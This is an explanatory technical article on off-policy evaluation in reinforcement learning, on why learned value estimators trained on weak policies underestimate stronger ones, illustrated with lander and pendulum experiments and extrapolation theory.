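# Why learned value estimators underestimate policies stronger than those they were trained on

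## What off-policy evaluation asks of a learned value estimator

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a policy, or decision rule, would perform, using only records produced by other policies. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Engineers use OPE when running the new policy would be expensive, dangerous or unethical. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) lists healthcare, recommendation systems, education, dialogue systems and robotics among the fields where this happens. The estimator is often a learned model, and such models tend to underestimate a strong policy when weak policies produced the records.

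### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard simulated task, the policy steers a small craft towards a landing pad. At every step it receives eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then chooses to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine. After each action the simulator issues a reward, a single number that rises as the craft nears the pad and slows, and falls as it tilts. Each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode counts as a solution if its rewards total at least 200.

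The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many researchers discount it: they multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards weigh less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a landing bonus of 100 points at step 200 adds only about 13 points to the return. Chance plays a part too (the lander starts with a random push), so one policy earns different returns in different episodes. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return,

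$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory (the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode), $p_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories under $\pi$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the episode.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows $\pi$. Averaging it over the starting states gives $J(\pi)$. The Q-function, or action-value function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

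The superscript $\pi$ matters because a state's value depends on what the policy will do next. Suppose the craft is falling fast, a little above the pad. Under a policy that never brakes in time, that state is worth roughly the crash penalty. Under a policy that fires the main engine at the right moment, the same state is worth roughly the landing bonus. A record of crashes from that height is therefore accurate evidence about the first policy but poor evidence about the second.

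### The estimation problem

In the formal problem, an analyst has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, or from several. The analyst can query a target policy $\pi$ for its action in any state but cannot run it in the real environment. The task is to compute an estimate $\hat{J}(\pi;\mathcal{D})$ close to $J(\pi)$. This is difficult because, as *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto et al., 2023) notes, the dataset contains feedback only for the actions that the behaviour policy selected. If the old lander always cut its engine near the ground, the dataset doesn't show what a late burn would have achieved.

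An estimate of $J(\pi)$ can be wrong because of bias or variance. If we drew many datasets from the same behaviour policy and computed an estimate from each, the bias would be the average of those estimates minus $J(\pi)$, and the variance would measure how widely they scatter around that average. Mean squared error, the usual score for an estimator, equals the squared bias plus the variance. Because the bias is squared, the score doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low on average.

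Suppose a lander policy's true value is 250 and estimates from ten datasets all fall between 115 and 125. The variance is small but the bias is about −130, so an analyst who checked only whether the estimates agreed would be wrongly confident in them. For studies that compare many target policies, a convenient summary is the signed bias, the mean of predicted minus true return, which is negative when the estimator underestimates on average.

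Computing that quantity requires the true return. In the field, analysts have only the estimate, so researchers study the quantity on tasks where they can run the target policy. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) used the average return over 10,000 episodes as the true value.

### Three kinds of learned estimator

Learned estimators differ in what goes into them and what comes out, and these differences decide where each has to generalise.

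A policy-to-return regressor takes a description of a whole policy and outputs its expected return. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) built one by supervised learning. They created a set of neural-network policies, ran each for a number of episodes to measure its return, and trained a second network to predict the return from the policy. They described each policy with a compact "fingerprint", its responses to a fixed number of artificial states, and tuned those states along with the predictor. In *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022) instead saved copies of a policy at intervals while it trained, so their collection ran from poor policies to good ones.

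Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) learns $Q^\pi$ for one target policy by repeated regression on one-step targets. It trains on logged transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and does not need a collection of scored policies. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied FQE to robot arms that act on camera images. It estimates the target policy's value by averaging the fitted Q-function over the starting observations and the policy's first actions, without producing any new trajectories.

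A learned simulator also uses logged transitions, but it predicts the environment rather than the value. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which neural networks predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The analyst then runs the target policy inside the model and averages the simulated returns. In robotics the model may generate video, which a second model scores for success.

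| Estimator | Training data | What the model represents | Estimate for a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-to-return regressor | Policies with measured returns | Expected return as a function of the policy | One prediction from the policy's description |
| FQE | Logged transitions, plus the target policy's actions in logged states | $Q^\pi$ for one target policy | Average of $Q^\pi$ over starting states |
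| Learned simulator | Logged transitions | Next state and reward, given state and action | Average return of imagined rollouts |

A trained regressor or simulator can score any number of policies, but an FQE fit evaluates only one, because its regression uses the target policy's actions. Some designs fall between these two types. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained a network on many synthetic OPE problems with known answers. Given the logged data and target policy for a new problem, the network predicts the policy's value with no further training.

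### Importance sampling and overlap

The main alternative avoids a model of value altogether and reweights the returns in the log. Importance sampling multiplies the return of each logged trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. The unknown physics of the environment cancels, which leaves a product over the steps, and the estimate is the average over the $N$ trajectories:

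$$\hat{J}_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\Big)\, G^i, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t^i .$$

This estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and every action the target policy might take has some chance under the behaviour policy. Statisticians call the second condition positivity, or overlap. Where it fails, the log contains no examples of the missing actions to reweight. Where it barely holds, the weights can become very large. Suppose a safe landing takes ten burns in a row, and at each of those steps the target policy fires with probability 0.9 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.1. A logged episode with all ten burns would carry a weight of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, for those steps alone, and the behaviour policy would produce it about once in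 ten billion attempts. The estimator is still correct on average over all possible logs, but almost every log collected in practice will contain no such landing, so the estimate from it will leave out the value of landing safely.

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of importance sampling can easily grow exponentially with episode length. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the average weight, which lowers the variance but introduces some bias. When it is applied to whole trajectories, its estimate is a weighted average of logged returns, so it cannot exceed the highest return in the log.

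Learned estimators have comparatively low variance, but Jiang and Li stress that their bias is generally hard to quantify from the data. Voloshin and colleagues compared thirty-three methods on eight simulated environments. They found that a large divergence between the target policy and the policy that generated the data hurts every method, but hurts learned estimators less when data are scarce, and they recommend FQE for severe mismatch. Practitioners who follow that advice will use learned estimators where the logged data contain the least information about the target policy.

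### Coverage, interpolation and extrapolation

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states the target policy would visit and the actions it would choose. Theorists summarise it in a concentrability coefficient, which grows as data on those states and actions become sparser. The larger the coefficient, the more data an analyst needs, even if the problem is otherwise simple. If the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions, according to Steier's (2026) survey of the theory, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*.

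Learned estimators can work with weaker coverage than importance sampling requires. Uehara and colleagues give the example of a model that is linear in a set of features. Importance sampling requires every action of the target policy to have some chance of appearing in the log. The linear model requires only some variation in the log along each direction in feature space that the target policy exploits, because it extrapolates the rest. That extrapolation is accurate only if the true relation stays linear beyond the data. If it doesn't, the estimate is wrong, and the fit to the logged data doesn't reveal the error.

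An estimator interpolates when it predicts at a point among its training examples, and extrapolates when it predicts outside their range. For FQE and learned simulators, the examples are state-action pairs. For a policy-to-return regressor, they are policies. A regressor trained on lander policies with returns between −200 and 50 interpolates, roughly speaking, when it scores a policy with a return of 20, and it extrapolates when it scores one with a return of 250.

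The second case is the usual one in practice, because a hospital or warehouse that evaluates a new policy typically has one in use already and hopes the new one is better. If it is, it does things the old policy seldom did and reaches states the old policy seldom reached. Harb and colleagues used their regressor to search for policies better than any in the training set, and they limited the length of the search because it could drift into regions with few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained on low-performing policies and tested predictions on the rest, and they describe the unseen strong policies as out-of-distribution.

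The target policy is not always stronger than the policies that produced the data. In one half of the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, the data come from whole training runs, including both successes and failures, and the target policies learned from those same data, so they behave much like the policies that produced them. Robot datasets often consist of human demonstrations, which may be better than the policy under evaluation. An estimator trained mostly on successes has little evidence about failure, and there is no reason to expect its errors to be underestimates too.

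Running several estimators side by side does not establish a policy's value. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports results from a learned simulator, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a combined method to triangulate the value of each policy, but all four draw on the same log and so share any gaps in its coverage. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating agreement among estimators as a diagnostic, because the estimators share assumptions.

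### What each error costs

An overestimate can lead a team to deploy a bad policy, so that a craft crashes or patients receive a worse treatment. An underestimate can lead the team to reject a good policy and keep the old one. Deploying an overrated policy soon produces results that contradict the estimate. Underestimates are easier to overlook because nobody runs the rejected policy to find out how well it performs.

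How much an underestimate matters depends on how the estimate is used. Deng and colleagues distinguish between ranking candidate policies and checking whether a policy meets a minimum value for deployment. Suppose three lander policies have true values of 90, 180 and 250, and an estimator outputs 40, 80 and 110. The estimator ranks them correctly, but a team that requires 200 points would reject all three, including the policy with a true value of 250, which solves the task.

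Kiyohara and colleagues examined the two errors in a setting where OPE only screens candidates and the $k$ policies with the highest estimated values go on to a live test. In their toy example, one estimator undervalues near-optimal policies and another overvalues poor ones. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and no regret, since both rank the truly best policy first. Kiyohara and colleagues prefer the first estimator because the second places worse policies on its shortlist of three, so the live test exposes users to more harm. This preference depends on the best policy not being among those the first estimator undervalues. A bias that grew with the strength of the policy could push the best candidate off the shortlist.

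The second example compares an estimator that consistently underestimates with one that picks policies at random. Each estimator's score is the improvement of its best shortlisted policy over the behaviour policy, divided by the spread of true values on the shortlist. The underestimating estimator scores higher when the behaviour policy has a value of 5, and the two tie at 10. At 15 the random estimator scores higher, because it is more likely to shortlist a policy better than the behaviour policy. The cases are constructed, so the exact crossover means little, but underestimation does seem to be a greater disadvantage when the behaviour policy is better.

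Some underestimation is deliberate. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, describes conservatism as a central principle of learning a policy from logged data, with the algorithm optimising a pessimistic lower bound on value where the behaviour policy rarely went. Safety checks before deployment can use a lower bound in the same way, but if the estimator is noisy, the check then rejects good policies because of variance alone. Jiang and Li showed that these rejections are partly avoidable. Replacing importance sampling with a doubly robust estimator, which combines reweighting with a learned Q-function, let the agent accept good policies more readily at the same level of safety against bad ones. More data will narrow an interval that is wide because of variance, but it will not change an estimate that is low because the model extrapolates badly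 unless the new data come from policies closer to the one being evaluated.

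## Training on the weakest policies and testing on the rest

To measure how badly an estimator extrapolates from weak policies to strong ones, researchers need a large set of policies with known values, from the worst to the best. They can then train the estimator on the weak policies and compare its predictions for the strong ones with the known values. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2022 with policy-to-return regressors on two simulated tasks. Training on the weakest fifth of the policies, rather than a random fifth, multiplied the squared error on the remaining policies by 17 to 105. Most predictions for strong policies were too low.

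### Two thousand policies per task

In the first task, *InvertedDoublePendulum*, a cart carries two poles joined end to end, and the policy earns reward for every step they stay up. The second, *LunarLanderContinuous*, is a version of the lander task in which the policy sets the engines' thrust on a continuous scale.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies for both tasks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For each task, they did 60 runs of a million steps, with 20 random seeds for each of three policy network update rates. They saved a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every ten updates. Most of the early checkpoints are poor policies, and most of the later ones are better.

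A training run can stay at one level of performance for a long time, so a simple random sample of checkpoints could contain too many policies from that level. The researchers therefore estimated each checkpoint's return from ten episodes, divided the range of returns into 50 intervals and drew 40 policies at random from each. This gave 2,000 policies per task, spread fairly evenly from worst to best. They then ran each selected policy for 200 episodes and took the average return as its true value. Averaging over 200 episodes reduces the random error to about a fourteenth of the standard deviation of single-episode returns, so noise in the measured returns can explain little of the results below.

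### The regressor and the two splits

The regressor follows the general design of Harb and colleagues. An encoder $f_\psi$ first turns the weights $\theta_\pi$ of the policy network into a vector of 256 numbers, the policy's representation. A second network $\mathbb{V}_\beta$, with two hidden layers of 128 units, then predicts the return from that vector. Training minimises the squared error

$$L(\beta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \in \mathbb{D}^{\text{train}}}\Big[\big(\mathbb{V}_\beta(f_\psi(\theta_\pi)) - \bar{G}_0(\pi)\big)^2\Big],$$

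where $\mathbb{D}^{\text{train}}$ is the set of training policies and $\bar{G}_0(\pi)$ is the average return of $\pi$ over its 200 episodes.

The output of $\mathbb{V}_\beta$ has no upper limit, but the network of Harb and colleagues can never predict more than the highest return in its training data. It divides the range between the lowest and highest returns in that data into equal buckets, assigns a probability to each bucket and uses these probabilities to average the midpoints. On a performance split, this design would make a network underestimate the best policies. The regressor of Zhang and colleagues could predict higher returns than any it had trained on.

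They split each set of 2,000 policies in two ways. For the random split, they drew the training policies uniformly from the whole range of performance. For the performance split, they trained on the policies with the lowest returns and tested on the rest. Both splits used training shares of 20%, 40% and 80%, or 400, 800 and 1,600 policies. If the 50 intervals are equally wide, the weakest 400 policies fill the lowest ten, so a regressor trained on them has examples from only the bottom fifth of the range of returns. A random split with the same share has as many examples, so the amount of data cannot explain a difference between the two.

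Most of the original paper is about how best to represent a policy, so the experiment compares seven representations:

| Representation | What the regressor receives |
|---|---|
| Raw parameters | The weights of the policy network, without a learned encoding |
| Random encoder | The output of an encoder left at its random starting weights |
| End-to-end | The output of an encoder trained only to improve the return prediction |
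| Contrastive | The output of an encoder trained to tell individual policies apart |
| Action-based | Vectors whose distances match differences in the policies' actions |
| Transition-based | Vectors whose distances match differences in the state changes the policies cause |
| Value-based | Vectors whose distances match differences in the returns the policies earn |

The action-based, transition-based and value-based encoders learn from an additional loss that aligns the distances. Computing that loss requires recorded behaviour from the training policies, but a trained encoder needs only a new policy's weights, so the regressor can score the policy before anyone runs it.

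### Errors on the pendulum

These are the average squared errors on the test policies of the pendulum task, over ten trials for the random split and five for the performance split:

| Representation | Random split, 20% | Performance split, 20% | Performance split, 40% | Performance split, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw parameters | 0.0059 | 0.1592 | 0.0684 | 0.0181 |
| Random encoder | 0.0056 | 0.1676 | 0.0752 | 0.0117 |
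| End-to-end | 0.0048 | 0.1783 | 0.0725 | 0.0135 |
| Contrastive | 0.0067 | 0.1567 | 0.0762 | 0.0100 |
| Action-based | 0.0044 | 0.1812 | 0.0843 | 0.0127 |
| Transition-based | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.0874 | 0.0158 |
| Value-based | 0.0046 | 0.1320 | 0.0584 | 0.0082 |

With a training share of 20%, the end-to-end error rises from 0.0048 on the random split to 0.1783 on the performance split, a factor of 37. The value-based error rises from 0.0046 to 0.1320, a factor of 29. On the performance split, the standard deviation across trials is below 0.011 for every representation, far smaller than the gap between the two splits.

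The regressor can predict strong policies well when it has trained on some of them. About four fifths of the random split's test policies come from the same upper part of the range as the performance split's. Even if these strong policies accounted for all of the regressor's error on the random split, their end-to-end error would average only about 0.006. Strong policies' returns may be harder to predict whatever the training data, but that can't be the main reason for the higher error on the performance split, which tests only strong policies.

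Zhang and colleagues also report the gap between training and test error, and subtracting that gap from the test error gives the error on the training policies. On the performance split with a 20% share, this training error is below 0.01 for six of the seven representations, so those regressors fitted the weak policies well and had large errors only on the strong ones. With raw parameters, the training error averages about 0.08, so in at least some trials the regressor failed to fit even the policies it was trained on. Its test error is partly due to this poor fit, so it is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the test errors of the other six.

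The random split is also a poor guide to which representation will extrapolate. Of the seven representations, the action-based and transition-based ones had the lowest random-split errors on the pendulum at 20%, but the highest errors on the performance split.

### Errors on the lander

The lander results have the same general pattern, with larger differences between representations:

| Representation | Random split, 20% | Performance split, 20% | Performance split, 40% | Performance split, 80% |
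|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw parameters | 0.0018 | 0.1898 | 0.1061 | 0.0102 |
| Random encoder | 0.0028 | 0.0729 | 0.0339 | 0.0127 |
| End-to-end | 0.0017 | 0.0656 | 0.0322 | 0.0029 |
| Contrastive | 0.0035 | 0.0589 | 0.0434 | 0.0061 |
| Action-based | 0.0015 | 0.1365 | 0.0193 | 0.0035 |
| Transition-based | 0.0015 | 0.0905 | 0.0215 | 0.0043 |
| Value-based | 0.0014 | 0.0473 | 0.0301 | 0.0032 |

The value-based representation has the lowest performance-split error at every training share on the pendulum, but only at 20% on the lander. At 40% on the lander, the action-based representation has the lowest error, though it differs from the transition-based one by no more than the variation between trials. Both have lower error than the value-based one. At 80%, the end-to-end representation has the lowest error by a small margin, but the standard deviations are too large for its difference from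 the value-based one to mean much.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the value-based representation does well in the hardest case because it keeps the information most relevant to predicting returns. They add that the action-based and transition-based representations gain an advantage as the training policies become more diverse. The lander errors at 40% fit that explanation, but on the pendulum at 40% the same two representations have the highest errors of all seven. Because results differ between the two tasks, the experiment doesn't establish which representation to use on a third.

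Errors on the performance split fall steeply as the training share grows, but they stay above those on the random split. At an 80% share, they are still about 3 to 6 times as large on the pendulum and 6 to 20 times as large on the lander. The decline could have several causes. A larger share adds more training policies, including stronger ones, so the remaining test policies lie closer to the training range. Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer when they had more data: 10,000 epochs at 20%, 50,000 at 40% and 100,000 at 80%.

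### The direction of the errors

The tables report squared errors, which don't show whether the regressors overestimated or underestimated the strong policies. The evidence for underestimation comes from calibration plots, which Zhang and colleagues drew for both tasks and both splits at the 20% share. These plot each training and test policy's predicted return against its true return. On the random split, the points lie close to the diagonal. On the performance split, the test points lie mostly below it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "an overall underestimation" and attribute it to the absence of high-performing policies from the training data.

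Each of Zhang and colleagues' plots comes from the best trial, at the moment in training when the test error was lowest. This choice favours predictions close to the truth, so it is unlikely to have produced the underestimation, and a typical trial would probably show a larger bias. But the plots don't show how large the bias usually is, and the paper gives neither a mean signed error nor a count of the points below the diagonal.

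The mean squared errors in the tables limit the size of the signed bias, because the square of the mean error can never exceed the mean squared error. On the pendulum at 20%, the bias is at most 0.42 in size for the end-to-end representation and 0.36 for the value-based one. On the random split, the limit is about 0.07 for both.

Zhang and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the learned representations, with each policy coloured by its return. After training on the random split, policies with different returns were fairly easy to tell apart. After training on the performance split, the better policies were harder to distinguish, though the value-based maps kept more of the structure. This would fit a regressor that gives similar, low predictions to strong policies of quite different quality. The maps are weaker evidence than the plots because t-SNE, which produced them, distorts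 distances.

### Comparison with a constant prediction

An error of 0.1783 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A useful baseline is an estimator that has learned nothing about strong policies and predicts the highest return in the training set for every test policy. Zhang and colleagues do not report this baseline, and the calculation here is not theirs.

Suppose the returns lie between 0 and 1 and are evenly spread, and the estimator trains on the lowest share $q$ of the policies. The training returns then run from 0 to $q$ and the test returns from $q$ to 1. If the estimator predicts $q$ for every test policy, its mean squared error is

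$$\frac{1}{1-q}\int_q^1 (x-q)^2\,dx = \frac{(1-q)^2}{3}.$$

Its signed bias is $-(1-q)/2$, because the average test policy has a return halfway between $q$ and 1.

| Training share | Signed bias of the constant | Squared error of the constant | Pendulum, end-to-end | Pendulum, value-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.40 | 0.213 | 0.1783 | 0.1320 |
| 40% | −0.30 | 0.120 | 0.0725 | 0.0584 |
| 80% | −0.10 | 0.013 | 0.0135 | 0.0082 |

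With a 20% share, the end-to-end regressor's error is only about 16% lower than the constant's, while the value-based error is 38% lower. With an 80% share, the end-to-end regressor does no better than the constant, and the raw-parameter and transition-based regressors do worse.

At 20% and 40%, all seven representations beat the constant on both tasks. Every test policy's true return is above $q$, so any prediction below $q$ is further from the truth than $q$ itself. Under these assumptions, the regressors must have beaten the constant by predicting returns above the training maximum for at least some strong policies, though they still extrapolated far too little.

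We can roughly estimate how far the predictions rise above $q$ if we suppose that they start at $q$ and increase linearly with the true return, with slope $s$. Accurate predictions would have a slope of 1, and a constant prediction of $q$ has a slope of 0. The squared error is then $(1-s)^2$ times that of the constant. The pendulum errors at 20% correspond to slopes of about 0.09 for the end-to-end representation and 0.21 for the value-based one. With these slopes, a policy with the best possible return of 1 would receive predictions of about 0.27 and 0.37, respectively. On the lander, the value-based error corresponds to a slope of about 0.53. These slopes are only illustrations, because the real predictions scatter around any such line and some of the error comes from that scatter.

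All of this depends on the scale of the returns, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. They must have rescaled the raw points. In the AAMAS 2026 version of their paper, ordinary PPO reaches an average return of about 9,344 on the pendulum and 219 on the lander. A squared error of 0.0048 in those units would mean that predictions for returns in the thousands were typically wrong by 0.07 points, which is not credible. A range of 0 to 1 is a natural choice, but if they divided by the standard deviation instead, the constant's error at 20% would be 2.56 and the regressors would look much better by comparison.

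Linear rescaling doesn't change the factor by which each error falls as the training share grows, as long as the same rescaling was used at all three shares. Between 20% and 80%, the constant's error falls by a factor of 16 because the training maximum rises and the test policies lie closer to it. On the pendulum, the end-to-end error falls by a factor of 13 and the value-based error by a factor of 16. An estimator that learned nothing about strong policies would have improved about as much, so the decline in the pendulum errors is little evidence that regressors extrapolate better with more data.

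### How far the result carries

The experiment covers two simulated tasks and one training algorithm, with small policy networks of two 32-unit layers. Because all the policies come from 60 runs per task, many of the strong test policies are probably later checkpoints of runs whose early checkpoints were in the training set. This overlap should make extrapolation easier than it would be for a new policy from a different algorithm or team. It may also inflate accuracy on the random split, because the training set can contain a near copy of a test policy from the same run.

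Zhang and colleagues tuned the regressor for the random split. They tried 27 combinations of batch size, network width and representation size on the pendulum with a random encoder, and kept one with the lowest error. All 27 errors lay between 0.0054 and 0.0069, so the settings made little difference on that split. Some settings might have extrapolated much better than others, but a random split could not have shown this. The regressors behind the reported performance-split errors were therefore not tuned to extrapolate, and other settings might have reduced those errors.

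The reported errors may also be too low. On the pendulum at 80%, the contrastive, action-based and value-based regressors have lower errors on the unseen strong policies than on the policies they trained on. This would be odd for a fully trained regressor, but it could easily happen if the errors in the tables came from the point in training when the test error was lowest. Zhang and colleagues say they used this point for the plots but do not say so for the tables. If they did, an analyst who doesn't know the true returns of strong policies could not choose that point and should expect larger errors.

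The 2026 conference version doesn't settle these points because its main text omits the OPE experiment. Zhang and colleagues instead tested the representations inside PPO, where they help estimate values during training. The value-based version had the highest returns on five of six tasks, including 241 on the lander against 219 for ordinary PPO. PPO keeps collecting data from its current policy, so the estimator doesn't have to generalize from weak policies to strong ones in the same way.

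*Lever* (2026) describes a system that chooses among stored policies, and new combinations of them, without running any of the candidates. Its predictor estimates each candidate's return from a vector that describes the policy's behaviour. The training set contains only policies already in the library at that stage. It excludes stronger ones trained from scratch, since a real user would not have them yet. Because the system uses the predicted returns only to rank candidates, it could still work with predictions as compressed as those on the pendulum, provided that they rise with the true return. Squared errors alone don't show whether they do.

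## Why a regression from policy to return predicts too little for strong policies

Zhang and colleagues attribute the underestimation in their plots to the lack of strong policies in the training data. This explains why predictions for strong policies are inaccurate, but not why most of them are too low. At least four mechanisms could lower these predictions. Strong policies may earn rewards that no training policy earned. Neural networks tend to extrapolate linearly or revert to an average outside their training range. Features learned from weak policies may not distinguish strong policies from one another. Sorting policies by return flattens the relation between features and return. The experiment didn't test these mechanisms separately, so the evidence for each comes partly from other studies and partly from calculation.

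### Reward in states that weak policies never reach

A policy's value is a sum over time steps, but we can also write it as a sum over states. Let $d_\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t P_\pi(S_t = s)$ be the expected number of visits that policy $\pi$ makes to state $s$, with later visits discounted, and let $r_\pi(s)$ be the average reward it earns there. Now let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of states that no training policy ever visits. The value splits into two parts:

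$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s \notin \mathcal{U}} d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s) \;+\; \sum_{s \in \mathcal{U}} d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s).$$

For every training policy the second sum is zero, so the training returns contain no information about the rewards in $\mathcal{U}$. Suppose two versions of the lander task are identical except that a safe landing earns 100 points in one and 500 in the other. If no training policy lands safely, both versions produce the same training data. A regressor trained on that data will predict the same return for a strong policy in both versions, although the true returns differ by 400 points. Adding more training policies of the same kind or using a larger network would not help.

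Rewards that the training policies never earned can be a large share of a stronger policy's return. In the lander task, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a craft earns about 100 to 140 points for reaching the pad and stopping, 10 for each leg that touches the ground, and 100 for landing safely. A policy that collects 260 points and loses 10 for using fuel has a return of 250. Policies that always crash never earn the landing bonus, which is two fifths of that return.

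A performance split tends to leave bonuses in $\mathcal{U}$ rather than penalties. A policy that often incurs a large penalty has a low return, so it goes into the training set, and the states where it was penalised are no longer unseen. Policies that often earn a large bonus have high returns and go into the test set. Unseen states could still hold penalties, and a regressor that left those out would predict too much. If a regressor predicted the first sum perfectly and left out the second, its error would be exactly minus the second sum.

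Unseen reward is probably not the main cause on the pendulum, though. Each episode starts with the poles nearly upright, and the policy earns reward at every step until they fall, so even a policy that fails within a few steps earns some reward for balancing. A strong policy mostly visits similar states many more times, which raises $d_\pi(s)$ but adds little in $\mathcal{U}$. With a 20% training share, six of the seven representations have smaller errors on the lander than on the pendulum. If unseen reward were the main cause, the lander's errors should be larger, because policies that crash never earn the landing bonus. This comparison assumes that the researchers put both tasks' returns on the same scale.

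Two other experiments suggest how much a regressor can learn from weak policies when little or no reward is hidden from those policies. Harb and colleagues used a task in which a cart balances a single pole. They generated 1,000 random policies, discarded every policy with an expected return above 30 (the maximum was 100) and trained their regressor on the rest. They then took new random policies and adjusted the weights step by step to raise the predicted return. Policies with a single linear layer reached a return of about 70, and those with a hidden layer came close to the maximum.

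Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) did something similar with classifiers of handwritten digits in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. Each classifier was a "policy", and its return was the negative of its classification loss. They collected randomly initialised classifiers with at most 12% accuracy on the training images, where guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, and trained a regressor to predict the loss. By following the regressor's gradient from a new random classifier, they reached about 65% accuracy on test images. Bad and good classifiers are scored on the same kind of images, so the unseen sum is empty here.

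In both cases the regressor had learned which changes improve a policy, even for policies much better than any in its training set. This suggests its predictions rose with the true return, but they could still have been too low.

### Linear continuation outside the training range

Even if training policies visit every relevant state, the return is not a simple function of the policy. For a task with finitely many states, Harb and colleagues write it in closed form as

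$$J(\pi) = d_0^\top (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi,$$

where $d_0$ holds the probabilities of the starting states, $P_\pi$ the probabilities of moving between states under $\pi$, and $r_\pi$ the average reward in each state. The inverse equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, with one term for each time step. A small change in the policy alters every term, and its effects compound over the episode. To predict a strong policy's return from weak ones, a network would have to continue this curve correctly beyond its data.

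Xu and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what networks do instead. They looked mainly at feedforward networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the part of the regressor that predicts return from a policy's representation is a network of this type.

Suppose an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, so that it equals $tv$ with $t$ growing. Xu and colleagues proved that the output $f$ approaches a straight line:

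$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $h$ is any further distance and $\beta_v$ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the same pattern appeared almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

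These networks therefore extrapolated poorly when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. They did well when it was linear, but only if the training inputs covered enough directions. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input dimension constant during training or restricted some dimensions to one sign. Training data from weak policies could easily have such gaps, for instance if none of the policies fires the engine near the ground.

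The theory predicts the shape of the error but not its sign. A straight line falls below a curve that steepens and rises above one that flattens out. For a simple example, take a task that pays one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and a policy that fails with the same probability $q$ at every step. Its expected return is $(1-(1-q)^{1000})/q$:

| Chance of failing at each step | Expected return |
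|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 632 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 952 |

Suppose the regressor's input is the number of tenfold reductions in the failure rate, and its training policies come from the first two rows. A straight line through them rises by 90 points per row, so it predicts 190 for the third row, less than a third of the true 632. In tasks that reward survival, as the pendulum task roughly does, weak policies lie where the curve is still getting steeper, so a straight line from there will be too low. But the curve's steepness depends on the choice of input, and nobody can choose a learned representation's scale in advance, as in this example.

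### Drift towards the average training return

A second line of research found that predictions for unfamiliar inputs approach a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this constant the optimal constant solution. It is the best single prediction for the training data if the network must ignore its input. For squared error, that is the mean of the training labels:

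$$\arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (c - y_i)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i.$$

They trained image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions, then tested them on data that differed from the training data, such as blurred photographs, sketches or reviews by other users. The predictions were generally closer to the constant on test sets that a simple classifier could more easily tell from the training data.

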